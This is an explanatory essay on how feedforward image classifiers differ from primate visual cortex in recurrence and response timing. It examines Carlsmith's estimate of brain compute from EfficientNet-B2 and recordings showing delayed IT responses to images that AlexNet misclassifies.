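# Recurrence, response timing and continuous video: what single-image classifiers leave out of visual cortex

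## What a classifier does in one pass and what visual cortex does in a second

Visual cortex is the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and picks a name for its main object from a fixed list. During the 2010s, classifiers came close to human accuracy on standard tests of this skill. They also offered a way to estimate the brain's computing power, because the arithmetic operations in a program can be counted. If a classifier does the same job as some part of visual cortex, the number of operations it performs per second gives an estimate of that part's computing power, which can then be scaled up to the whole brain.

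A classifier processes one still picture in a single pass, while visual cortex works continuously, so the two are hard to compare per second. Neurons in visual cortex signal to one another in loops, and their response to a picture keeps changing for hundreds of milliseconds. The eyes see sharply only at the centre of gaze, and they jump several times a second across a scene that may itself be moving. How much these differences matter depends on what the classifier computes and how the estimate uses it.

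### One run of a classifier

The network used for the estimate belongs to EfficientNet, a family of classifiers from Google. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) lists every stage of the smallest member, EfficientNet-B0. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 numbers in total.

The first layer places a 3-by-3 grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies the 27 numbers under it by 27 weights fixed during training, and adds up the results. It repeats this across the whole picture with 32 different sets of weights, which takes about 11 million multiplications and produces 32 maps of 112 by 112 values, or about 400,000 values in all. Later layers apply variations of this operation to the previous layer's maps. The final stage receives 1,280 maps of 7 by 7 values, averages each map to a single number, and combines these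 numbers into a score for each category. The standard test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

In mathematical terms the network is a chain of functions, one per layer, applied to a picture $X$:

$$\mathcal{N}(X) = F_k(\dots F_2(F_1(X)))$$

In a run like this, called a feedforward pass, each $F$ acts once, and no layer's output returns to that layer or to an earlier one. The network also carries nothing over from one picture to the next, because its weights stay fixed after training and it doesn't store earlier inputs. Given a film frame by frame, it would label each frame as if it were a single photograph, so playing the film backwards would produce the same labels in reverse order.

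The usual unit of computation for a pass is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. EfficientNet-B0 needs 0.39 billion FLOPs per image. Tan and Le made the larger members of the family by adding layers, adding maps per layer and enlarging the input image. The number of FLOPs rises in proportion to the number of layers, but with the square of the number of maps per layer and the square of the image's side length, so doubling the image's width and height quadruples the computation. EfficientNet-B2, the version relevant to the brain estimate, takes images of 260 by 260 pixels and needs 1.0 billion FLOPs. Its first choice is right on 80.1% of the ImageNet test images, and the right answer is among its top five on 94.9%.

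### The ventral stream and its connections

A human retina has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, but only about a million nerve fibres lead out of it. They run to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, which sends signals on to primary visual cortex (V1). The pathways divide after V1. One of them, the ventral stream, supports object recognition and runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. On the traditional account, neurons in V1 respond to lines and edges at particular angles, neurons in V4 respond to colours and curves, and an experimenter can tell from the activity of IT neurons which object the animal is looking at. Much of the research on this pathway concerns core object recognition, which is the rapid identification of the main object within a single fixation (one pause of the gaze), despite changes in the object's position,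 size and pose.

The resemblance between these layered networks and the ventral stream is partly deliberate. According to *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023), the engineers who built them tried to stay close to the ventral stream's anatomy. After 2012, when larger data sets and faster computers had made the networks accurate, neuroscientists found that they were also the best available models of how the brain recognizes objects. Even so, in the results usually cited, they predict only about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, V4 and IT.

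Signals in EfficientNet-B2 move only forward, whereas visual cortex also has feedback and lateral connections. A feedforward connection carries signals from an earlier area to a later one, as from the LGN to V1 or from V1 to V2. A feedback connection runs the other way, and a lateral connection joins neurons within one area. Feedback and lateral connections make recurrence possible, meaning that signals can travel in loops and a neuron's output can return to alter its later activity.

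Cortex has many connections of all these kinds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019* (2019), Shim, a vision scientist at Sungkyunkwan University, pointed out that more connections run from V1 back to the LGN than from the LGN to V1, and that V1 also has many lateral connections and a large input from areas such as V2. Shim thought it might be possible to say what percentage of V1's anatomy the feedforward account covers, but quite difficult to say what percentage of V1's function it covers. The brain estimate requires something close to the percentage for function.

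### Carlsmith's calculation

The grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can do, and what evidence from the brain could add to the answer. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways to estimate that power. He put most weight on adding up the signals that pass between neurons, which gave him 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s (1e13 means a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). As a partial check he used what he calls the functional method, which takes the compute used by a machine that can already do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The result covers running such a system, not training it. By Carlsmith's figures, ResNet-152, an older classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train.

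For visual cortex the machine is EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith treats it as roughly human-level on ImageNet, since at least one human annotator, allowed five guesses per picture, also scored 94.9%. One pass costs 1e9 FLOPs. People can recognise about ten images a second, so ten passes a second cost 1e10 FLOP/s. The rest of the calculation is

$$\text{brain FLOP/s} = \frac{10^{9} \times 10 \times k}{s}$$

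where $s$ is the share of the brain's capacity that does the classifier's job, and $k$ is the factor by which the classifier would have to grow to do that job as well as a person.

Carlsmith estimates $s$ in two steps. He first estimates that visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's roughly 1e11 neurons, and V1 alone 0.3% to 3%. The V1 range is based on a 1995 count of about 3e8 neurons, which may be too low by as much as a factor of ten, judging by newer counts in chimpanzees. He then guesses how much of that tissue's capacity goes into anything like image classification when a person recognises an object, from 10% of visual cortex down to 1% of V1.

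The values of $k$ are even rougher. The factor of 10 roughly accounts for the difference between a typical classifier's 150,000 input values and the optic nerve's million fibres. The factor of 100 reflects the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that is better, but still imperfect, at handling photographs unlike those in its training set. He got 1,000 by multiplying by ten again, and admits that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air".

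| Row | Share of visual cortex matched | Share of the brain ($s$) | Factor to human level ($k$) | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

In the middle row, ten passes a second require 1e10 FLOP/s, and a hundredfold increase to reach human level makes that 1e12. The classifier supposedly matches 1% of visual cortex, and visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain, so the matched portion is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling 1e12 FLOP/s up to the whole brain gives 1e15 FLOP/s if that portion is 0.1% and 1e16 if it is 0.01%.

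The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 30,000. A factor of 100 comes from the guess about human level, about 33 from the guess about the share of visual cortex, and 10 from the uncertain neuron counts. Carlsmith holds the 1e9 and the ten fixed throughout, so they don't add to the spread.

The estimate depends on both the choice of network and the choice of task. In Tan and Le's comparison, Inception-v4, a slightly older network with practically the same accuracy as EfficientNet-B2, needs 13 billion FLOPs per image. The same calculation with Inception-v4 would have made the brain 13 times as powerful. The FLOPs needed for a given accuracy have continued to fall. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) describes a regular pattern in which a record score on ImageNet at first takes a great many FLOPs and soon afterwards far fewer, and Tan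 and Le released a more efficient successor family, EfficientNetV2, in 2021. The 1e9 figure therefore reflects the efficiency of networks in 2019. The choice of task matters more. EfficientDet-D7, a contemporary network from the same line of work that also marks where each object is, needs about 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) calls his values for the two guesses "very made-up". His more fundamental worry is that the share $s$ may not be well defined, which he illustrates with a borrowed question, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" There is no clear basis for feeling sure even that the answer is at least a millionth.

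Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1. The image on the screen accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in those the average was about 28%. A classifier-based model captured about half of the variation that the image could explain. Half of 28% in half of the neurons gives a rough figure of 7%, which makes an estimate of 1% for V1 look cautious. But a network can predict a neuron's firing without doing what the neuron does, so I would not rely much on the 7%.

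Image classification is also a narrow task. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), Storrs, a vision researcher then at Justus Liebig University, called naming the main object in an image "a tiny portion" of what the visual system can do. She said that most of vision is understanding the surroundings as a three-dimensional space full of objects with materials, depth and uses, and that recognition probably builds on this understanding. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is not far too low, which seems about as much as they can support.

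### Ten images a second

The figure of ten comes from the conversation with Shim. The notes put it as a matter of fair consensus in the field that human vision can recognize about ten images per second, one every 100 ms, and they cite no experiment. They add a caution: "this doesn't mean that it takes 100 ms to recognize an image". A person may well recognise a picture that stays on the screen for less than 100 ms, provided no other pictures come just before and after it. (Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had used ten frames a second in a much earlier estimate for the retina, but for a different reason: at about that rate people stop seeing the frames as separate pictures.)

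Shim's caution relates to the distinction between latency and throughput, which the whole estimate depends on. Latency is the time from an image's appearance to the response or answer it produces. Throughput is the number of images handled per second. It is the inverse of latency only if each image has to leave the system before the next can enter.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that V1, V2, V4 and IT each work on an image for 50 ms and then pass it on. The latency, or the time to get an answer for one image, is 200 ms. But V1 can start on the next image after 50 ms, while V2 works on the previous one, so the throughput is 20 images a second. Dividing one by the latency would give only 5. If feedback from IT instead keeps V1 occupied with the same image for the full 200 ms, the latency stays the same but the images no longer overlap, and throughput drops to 5 images a second. At 1e9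 FLOPs per image, the overlapping version uses 2e10 FLOP/s and the version with feedback uses 5e9.

Computers can also take longer to process an image than the average time between finished images. Tan and Le timed EfficientNet-B1, the next size down from B2, at 0.098 seconds per image on one core of an ordinary processor. They ran one image at a time, so the throughput was the inverse, about ten images a second. Graphics cards work on many images at once. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) gives a throughput of 279 images a second for EfficientNet-B2 on a single card, in batches of 64. If the card finishes one batch before starting the next, each batch, and so each image in it, takes about 230 ms, even though the card averages one image every 3.6 ms.

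Carlsmith's multiplication has the right form, because the brain estimate needs a throughput and ten images a second is one. The time people take to recognise a single picture could not replace the ten without a further assumption about how much the processing of successive pictures overlaps. The shortest exposure at which people still recognise a picture could not replace it either, since the brain can go on working on the picture after the screen has gone blank.

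### Loops, time and a moving eye

Ten feedforward passes over ten unrelated stills are an odd description of a second of seeing, most obviously because they leave out recurrent loops. Kar et al. (2019) looked for images on which recurrence might matter by comparing humans and monkeys with AlexNet, a classifier without recurrence. They found "challenge images", which the primates identify easily and AlexNet does not. Bowers et al., however, argue that people identify objects too fast to rely on recurrence.

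A classifier outputs a single set of scores, but the ventral stream's response changes over time. Jozwik et al. (2023) summarise earlier recordings in which different information about an object emerged at different times, with features such as those of a face appearing first, then the object's category, then the individual's identity.

EfficientNet-B2 receives every part of its picture at the same resolution, whereas the eye supplies foveated input, which is dense at the centre of gaze and increasingly coarse towards the edge. The region of sharp colour vision is about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. The eyes compensate by moving about three times a second. Each fast movement is a saccade, and the pause between two saccades, typically 200 to 300 ms, is a fixation. The brain suppresses visual input during saccades and somehow combines input across fixations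 while the scene keeps moving.

Each of these gaps may change what the system can do, or only how it does it. Loops are the clearest case where the method can differ while the abilities stay the same. Suppose a block of ten layers feeds its output back to its own input and runs four times. A feedforward network of forty layers, with the same ten sets of weights repeated four times, gives exactly the same answer with the same amount of arithmetic. Rewriting a recurrent network this way is called unrolling. The loops in cortex therefore do not by themselves show that a feedforward network must fall short, since they may just be a way to get the effect of forty layers from the neurons for ten.

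If a classifier and visual cortex differ only in how they do the same task, a feedforward network can still stand in for the slice of cortex, and the calculation needs at most a different amount of computation per image or a different number of images per second. If cortex can do something that the classifier cannot, the classifier does only part of the slice's job, and either $k$ has to go up or $s$ has to come down.

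## The case from speed and wiring for and against a single pass

A signal has to travel all the way round a loop before it can change anything, which takes time. If people recognise objects in little more time than signals need to reach the end of the ventral stream, then recognition probably depends mostly on a single feedforward pass, and a classifier is a fair model of that pass. The anatomy suggests otherwise, since nearly every forward path in visual cortex is paired with one running back.

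### The hundred-step rule

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard put forward the best-known argument from speed in 1982. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) explains it. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. At 5 ms per response, half a second allows 100 responses in sequence, so the brain gets from seeing a picture to naming it in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

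Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer, which fetches stored instructions and carries them out in turn. Such a machine built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude, so the brain has to do a great deal at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, defended the older view of the mind as something like a program. In a passage that Chater and Oaksford quote, they replied that the argument from speed excludes only an "absurd" hypothesis about how the brain might implement such a program.

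The hundred-step rule leaves plenty of room for loops, which neither side was arguing about. Feldman and Ballard, who proposed the rule, used a network full of loops as an example of fast parallel computation. It models the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Each unit represents one reading of a corner, a line or the whole cube. Units with compatible readings excite each other through two-way links, units with rival readings inhibit each other, and activity circulates until one complete reading dominates. The version in Feldman and colleagues' 1987 report has 26 units and 138 links. A person's view of the cube flips in under a second, so Feldman and Ballard evidently thought a hundred steps were enough for a loop to settle.

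The rule also limits only the number of sequential steps, not how much arithmetic runs in parallel within each step. An estimate in FLOP/s depends mostly on the amount of parallel arithmetic. ResNet-152, the older classifier in Carlsmith's report, has 152 layers, so it would exceed the rule's limit of a hundred steps if each layer took one neural response, but it needs only about 1e10 FLOPs per picture.

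The rule counts against loops only if the deadline is much shorter than half a second. Part of the half second goes into moving a finger or the mouth, and since the 1990s researchers have run experiments to try to measure how much is left for vision.

### Recognition within 150 milliseconds

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot (1996) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they reported whether a natural scene contained an animal. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, give reaction times as short as about 350 ms for people in such tasks and about 250 ms for monkeys. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* describes people reporting animals as early as 250 ms. The scalp recordings are a better measure of recognition speed because they exclude the time needed to move the hand. They showed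 signals that reflected recognition within 150 ms of the picture appearing.

Eye movements can be even faster. In later experiments that the same article describes, people's eyes began to move selectively towards the target 100 to 120 ms after the pictures appeared. This is almost too fast for the feedforward account, because the first wave of activity takes about 100 ms to reach IT cortex and a command to the eye muscles takes more time. The fastest eye movements may therefore depend on signals from earlier in the visual system, in which case they are weak evidence of how long the ventral stream takes.

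Another weakness of the animal task as evidence about recognition in general is that participants know what they are looking for before the picture appears. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* treats this knowledge as a cue, and recommends experiments in which the viewer starts with at least eight possible objects in mind and learns only afterwards which question to answer. A yes-or-no answer about animals at 150 ms doesn't show that the brain could by then have named whatever object was shown.

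Recordings from IT avoid this problem because the animal doesn't need to perform a task. Chou Hung and colleagues (2005) recorded from IT neurons while monkeys looked at pictures, including some of objects they had not been trained on. They tested how well a simple calculation could identify the object from the neurons' activity. The calculation counts each neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) over a short interval, multiplies each count by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a calculation this simple succeeds, the ventral stream has already done the hard part, which is grouping together the very different images that one object can cast on the eye.

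DiCarlo and colleagues summarise this study and later ones. Spike counts over about 50 ms are enough to identify an object, and a few hundred neurons bring accuracy close to its maximum. Weights that work for an object in one position still work when it moves by 3 degrees, shrinks to a third of its size or grows to three times its size. The information is available from about 100 ms after the picture appears, and is most reliable in the first 50 ms after that because firing rates are then highest. Dividing the response into finer time slices adds little information about which object it is.

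A feedforward network can produce a representation about as good as IT's. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) made 1,960 images by placing 49 computer-modelled objects from seven categories at random sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds. They showed each image to monkeys for 100 ms and recorded from 168 sites in IT. They then compared how easily the category could be computed from the IT recordings and from the last layers of several networks. The best networks of the day, including AlexNet, matched IT, while models of V1 and V2 did barely better than chance.

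This is good evidence that one pass is enough to recognize objects, at least when each picture has one main object and there are only seven categories to choose from. It is weaker evidence that IT used only one pass, because Cadieu and colleagues counted spikes from 70 to 170 ms, and the later part of that window falls well after the first wave has reached IT. If feedback improves the IT response within a few tens of milliseconds, its effects are already in the recordings that the networks matched. Cadieu and colleagues leave open whether the networks and the brain use similar mechanisms.

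### The core object recognition hypothesis

Drawing on these findings, DiCarlo and colleagues proposed that a "largely feedforward cascade" of operations accounts for core object recognition, and that a pattern of firing rates over about 50 ms in IT represents the object's identity. They limit core object recognition to roughly the central 10 degrees of the visual field and to pictures shown for less than 200 ms, with no advance cue about the object or its location.

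DiCarlo and colleagues compare two ways the ventral stream might be organised. It could work like a car assembly line, where each worker does one small job and passes the result on, and nobody at the end of the line sends instructions back to the start. Or it could work like an army, where foot soldiers report uncertain sightings through sergeants to lieutenants, and the officers, who see more of the whole, tell the soldiers where to look again. For core recognition, DiCarlo and colleagues favour the assembly line, mainly because it is the simpler hypothesis and the timing seems to allow it.

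Their claim concerns only loops between areas, such as a signal that goes from V1 to IT and back to V1. They expect fast loops within an area (under 10 ms) to be an integral part of the first IT response. An example is a circuit that divides each neuron's activity by the combined activity of its neighbours. They also think finding a figure in a crowded scene almost certainly needs feedback, further eye movements or both.

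Defining the task with a 200 ms time limit selects the kind of recognition that is easiest to explain without long loops and excludes harder cases. The limit has some justification, since 200 ms is about the length of a natural fixation and people already recognise objects well at that duration. But it restricts only how long the picture is shown, not how long the brain works on it, so accurate answers to briefly shown pictures don't by themselves show that a single pass produced them.

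### Counting stages and spikes

By a rough count, the timing is tight. Each cortical area first responds about 10 ms after the one before it, or 15 ms by some estimates. The shortest description of the route to IT has seven stages: the retina, the LGN, V1, V2, V4, posterior IT and anterior IT. At 15 ms each, these would take 105 ms, slightly more than the 100 ms that pass before IT becomes active. At 10 ms each, they would take 70 ms, although the retina contains several layers of cells and needs longer than one ordinary stage.

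Counting backwards from IT is safer. If anterior IT starts to respond at 100 ms and each of the four steps from V1 takes 10 ms, then V1 starts at 60 ms, V2 at 70 ms, V4 at 80 ms and posterior IT at 90 ms. With 15 ms steps, V1 starts at 40 ms. Either way, the retina and the LGN take about half of the time, and the cortical part of the first pass takes only 40 to 60 ms.

A pass this brief leaves time for very few spikes. A neuron firing at 100 spikes per second, a fairly high rate, produces one spike every 10 ms, so it can fire once, or occasionally twice, before the next area begins to respond. By the time anterior IT starts responding at 100 ms, a V1 neuron that has been firing at this rate since 60 ms may have produced four or five spikes, but only the earliest can have affected IT, because the signals from the rest have not yet arrived.

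This rules out a scheme in which each area measures its inputs' firing rates before passing anything on. If every cortical area collected spikes for 50 ms first, the five areas from V1 to anterior IT would need 250 ms in total. Each area must therefore act on a very incomplete sample of spikes. This can work because a neuron has thousands of inputs, and one spike from each of many neurons can replace many spikes from one. The order in which spikes arrive may also help, since strongly driven neurons tend to fire sooner. *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony* (1996) reports simulations in which simple model neurons did fairly sophisticated visual processing with only one spike each.

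However, the usable IT response continues past its onset. The response from 100 to 150 ms draws on all the signals that left V1 between about 60 and 110 ms. V2 and V4 are also active for most of that time and may already be sending signals back.

According to DiCarlo and colleagues, experiments by Mary Potter in the 1970s and by Christian Keysers and colleagues (2001) showed that viewers can recognise pictures shown in a continuous stream at less than 100 ms each. These results concern throughput more than latency, but they limit how long a recurrent loop can take before new input interferes with it.

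The longer a feedback loop is, the longer each picture must last for the returning signal to reach V1 before the next picture does. Suppose that V1 starts responding to a picture after 60 ms, that each step between areas takes 10 ms, and that a new picture replaces the old one in V1 as soon as it arrives. A signal that travels back from anterior IT to V1 area by area gets there at 140 ms, so it arrives in time only if each picture lasts longer than 80 ms. If the pictures change every 100 ms, the next one reaches V1 at 160 ms, after the signal. If they change every 50 ms, the next one reaches V1 at 110 ms, before the signal. Feedback from V2 reaches V1 at 80 ms, so it arrives in time if each picture lasts longer than 20 ms. Rapid streams are therefore some evidence against a need for the longest loops, but almost no evidence against a need for the shortest.

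The assumption about displacement is also rather harsh. Neurons may continue to respond to a picture for a while after the next one has arrived. (Experimenters make use of the interference by showing a patterned image straight after a picture, a technique called backward masking.)

### Connections that run backwards

Cortex has six layers, and anatomists can often tell whether a connection runs forward or back by the layers where it starts and ends. Forward connections start in the upper layers of one area and end in layer 4 of the next. Feedback connections start in the lower layers and end above and below layer 4. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen (1991) used these patterns to arrange the visual areas of the macaque monkey in a hierarchy, and their survey is the usual source for the claim that feedback is nearly universal.

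*Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues, 2013) states, citing earlier work, that almost every area that receives connections from another area also sends connections back. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014) adds that feedback connections in the ventral stream are nearly as dense as forward ones. Each area also has extensive two-way connections among its own neurons, both excitatory and inhibitory.

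The brain is unlikely to maintain so many connections for nothing, but they could be very important to the animal and still do little in the first 150 ms of recognising a clear picture. One possible use is attention. Wyatte and colleagues point out that signals from the frontal and parietal lobes, which direct attention, usually reach early visual areas 200 to 300 ms after a picture appears, and 150 to 170 ms after at the earliest. That is too late to help with the first usable IT response.

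Feedback might also help with learning, by adjusting the strengths of connections over days or years so that a later pass can run forward almost unaided. Artificial networks are trained in a broadly similar way. Error signals pass backwards through the layers to adjust the weights, and once training is over nothing travels backwards. If cortical feedback served only this purpose, its absence from a trained classifier would not affect Carlsmith's calculation, which leaves out the computation used in training.

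O'Reilly and colleagues argue that loops are important, but they found them unnecessary for clear pictures. They built a model of the ventral stream with two-way connections between its layers, trained it on 100 categories of object and tested it on objects it had not seen. It was right 92.2% of the time when it could combine its answers over several views. On the same task, a network with the same layers and no loops scored 88.6%, and another, adjusted so that fewer of its units were active at once, scored 94.6%. O'Reilly and colleagues expect loops to help when part of the object is hidden, and they note that on easy pictures a loop can do slight harm by magnifying small errors.

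A count of connections can't show how much of recognition depends on them, because it doesn't measure how they affect the neurons they reach or when that effect matters.

### How many loops fit

Feedback between neighbouring areas is quick. Wyatte and colleagues cite recordings in which it acted on the lower area as little as 10 ms after the first forward response. An area sends signals both up and down as soon as it responds, even in anaesthetised animals, which suggests that no deliberate effort is involved. The table gives estimates of when a signal would reach anterior IT after one or more detours, assuming that the direct signal arrives at 100 ms and that every step, forward or back, takes the same time.

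| Route from V1 to anterior IT | Area visits | Arrival with 10 ms steps | Arrival with 15 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 5 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| One loop between neighbouring areas | 7 | 120 ms | 130 ms |
| Two such loops | 9 | 140 ms | 160 ms |
| Three such loops | 11 | 160 ms | 190 ms |
| Up to anterior IT, back to V1 area by area, and up again | 13 | 180 ms | 220 ms |

The most reliable part of the IT response runs from 100 to 150 ms. One loop between neighbouring areas fits comfortably into that window at either speed, and two fit if each step takes 10 ms, but the full trip back to V1 and up again does not. By this estimate, the speed of recognition is a fairly strong argument against the full trip but a weak one against short loops. The estimate also leaves out loops within an area, which are faster still. It may even overstate the time that loops add, because a neuron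 that fires early can influence its neighbours while they are still receiving their first input.

The 10 ms figure is a best case, though. Wyatte and colleagues report that most findings put the arrival of feedback in V1 at around 100 ms, with a probable peak between 90 and 110 ms. That is later than the 80 ms the table gives for a single loop from V2. A change in V1's response at 100 ms would take another 40 to 60 ms to affect anterior IT, so its effect would arrive between 140 and 160 ms, at the end of the window or just after it. Feedback to V1 may therefore contribute little to the earliest usable answer. Feedback from IT to V4 is more likely to contribute, because the changed signal has a shorter path back to IT.

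If short loops do contribute, they may add little to a count of operations. Unrolling one loop between neighbouring stages turns a chain of five stages into a chain of seven. If every stage used the same amount of arithmetic, the total per picture would rise by 40%, which is small in an estimate whose rows differ by factors of thousands. The full trip from the last stage back to the first and up again would multiply the total by 2.6.

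Neither argument can settle whether recognition needs any of these loops. A single pass remains a good first approximation, but *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that IT responses keep changing even when the picture does not. If those changes contribute to recognition, some pictures should take longer to recognize than others. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, reasoned that the slow ones should include the challenge images that a feedforward network gets wrong.

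## Recordings of how the response to a still image changes over time

Kar and colleagues tested this prediction in two monkeys by measuring how soon IT activity was good enough to identify the object in an image. IT activity reached that point about 30 ms later for challenge images than for images that AlexNet also gets right. In other experiments, IT responses to an unchanging picture sharpened or reversed within about 100 ms. A network that produces one fixed output per picture can't reproduce such changes, although a mechanism simpler than recurrence might cause them.

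### Images that AlexNet gets wrong

The 1,320 test images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, faces and planes. Most (1,120) were grey computer renderings of an object at varying sizes, positions and angles against an unrelated background, and the other 200 were photographs. Some objects had missing parts or were partly hidden. Kar and colleagues used AlexNet's mistakes to choose the images, whereas earlier researchers had often picked one such difficulty in advance and asked whether it required recurrence.

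In each trial a monkey saw an image for 100 ms, then a blank screen for 100 ms, and then chose between two objects by looking at one of them. Eighty-eight people did the same task online. Kar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same choices from the values in AlexNet's second-to-last layer.

They measured accuracy as d′ ("d prime"), which corrects for any bias towards choosing a particular object:

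$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is how often the viewer chooses an object when it is in the image, $F$ is how often the viewer chooses it when it is absent, and $z$ converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A viewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. If both kinds of error are equally common, a viewer who is right 69% of the time has a d′ of 1, and one who is right 89% of the time has a d′ of 2.5.

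An image counted as a challenge image if the primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and as a control image if the two differed by no more than 0.4. That gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images, with the other 905 in neither group. Kar and colleagues balanced the two groups so that the monkeys were about equally accurate on both. The monkeys still took 12 ms longer on average to respond to the challenge images, and people took 25 ms longer.

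### Object solution time

To find out when IT had enough information to identify each object, Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites in the two monkeys' IT cortex. They counted the spikes at each site in every 10 ms slice of the response and averaged the counts over many showings of the same image. For each slice, they trained ten classifiers, one per object, each using a weighted sum of the counts, as Hung and colleagues had done. They tested the classifiers on images not used in training and converted the scores into a d′ for each image.

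The object solution time is when this d′ comes within the error margin of the monkeys' d′ for the same image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monkeys score 2.6 on a picture of a bear and the classifiers score 1.2 from the slice at 110 ms, 2.0 at 120 ms and 2.6 at 130 ms. If the margin is very small, the solution time is about 130 ms.

The median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT eventually matched the monkeys' accuracy on about 97% of the control images and 91% of the challenge images, so the ventral stream solves most of the images that AlexNet fails on.

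The two medians do not measure when a monkey knows what it has seen. A monkey sees each image once per trial, so it can't average over repeats, and the rest of its brain has to read IT's activity without new weights every 10 ms. The changing weights matter because classifiers trained on slices from about 100 to 130 ms did not work on later ones. The gap between the two groups is more trustworthy than either median, and it stayed at about 30 ms when Kar and colleagues used only half of the sites.

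Images on which AlexNet had a larger disadvantage also tended to have longer solution times (rank correlation 0.44). The object's size, its distance from the centre of gaze and whether something was in front of it predicted solution time only weakly.

### Controls for a slow start

IT neurons began to respond to both groups of images at practically the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 ms, so the 30 ms delay for the challenge images was not simply due to their signals reaching IT later. In V4, neither the start nor the peak of the response differed significantly between the groups. Some challenge images drove IT sooner than average but still had solution times near 200 ms.

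Simple visual properties such as contrast and fineness of detail can also affect the timing of IT responses. Kar and colleagues adjusted 118 images from each group so that these properties matched, repeated the recordings and found a gap of about 24 ms. For the original images, the gap was close to 30 ms at high and low levels of clutter, blur, contrast and object size.

The delay seems to be largely automatic, rather than an effect of the task such as extra effort on difficult images. It was still about 28 ms when the same monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot while the images were shown. In older recordings from two monkeys that had never learned the task, it was about 34 ms, compared with 30 ms in the trained monkeys for the same images and a matching number of sites.

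To test whether the monkeys needed the later activity, Kar and colleagues showed a scrambled pattern for 500 ms immediately after each image. This backward masking hurt performance more on the challenge images. The monkeys' d′ was 0.5 lower on challenge images than on controls when images were shown for 34 ms, and 0.81 lower at 67 ms. At 267 ms the difference disappeared. These results link the late activity to behaviour, but a mask would interrupt any slow process, whether or not it was recurrent.

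### What networks predict early and late

Kar and colleagues also tested how well AlexNet's values for an image predicted the response at each IT site. They fitted a weighted sum of these values to the site's responses to half of the images and tested it on the other half. They fitted new weights for each time slice, so the predictions could change over time even though AlexNet's values don't.

AlexNet explained about 44% of the variation that any model could explain from 90 to 110 ms, but less than 20% after 150 ms. The measure corrects for noise, so the drop isn't due to less reliable late responses. However, each figure includes only images that IT had not yet solved at that point, so the late figures come mostly from challenge images.

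AlexNet is an eight-layer network from 2012, and other feedforward networks may correctly classify images that it gets wrong. Kar and colleagues therefore tried networks with more than 20 layers, including Inception-v4, which is about as accurate as EfficientNet-B2. The deeper networks got more of the images right and predicted the late IT response better, by an average of 5.8 percentage points, but most of that response remained unexplained. The images they still got wrong had even longer solution times in IT than the original challenge images.

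CORnet, a shallower network with loops inside each of its four areas, also matched the late response better than AlexNet did. Its first steps best matched the early response, and its later steps the late response. This would be expected if extra passes through a loop can serve a similar function to extra layers, as unrolling suggests.

The 30 ms delay is enough time for at least two more processing stages, or about one loop between neighbouring areas. The recordings can't show where the loop is, if there is one. The possibilities Kar and colleagues list are connections within IT, feedback between IT and earlier areas, signals from structures deeper in the brain, and prefrontal cortex. Later experimenters switched off part of prefrontal cortex to test that last possibility.

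### Coarse information before fine

Kar and colleagues looked for the time at which one fixed question about an image could be answered from the neural response. Other researchers have found that the kind of information in the response also changes over time.

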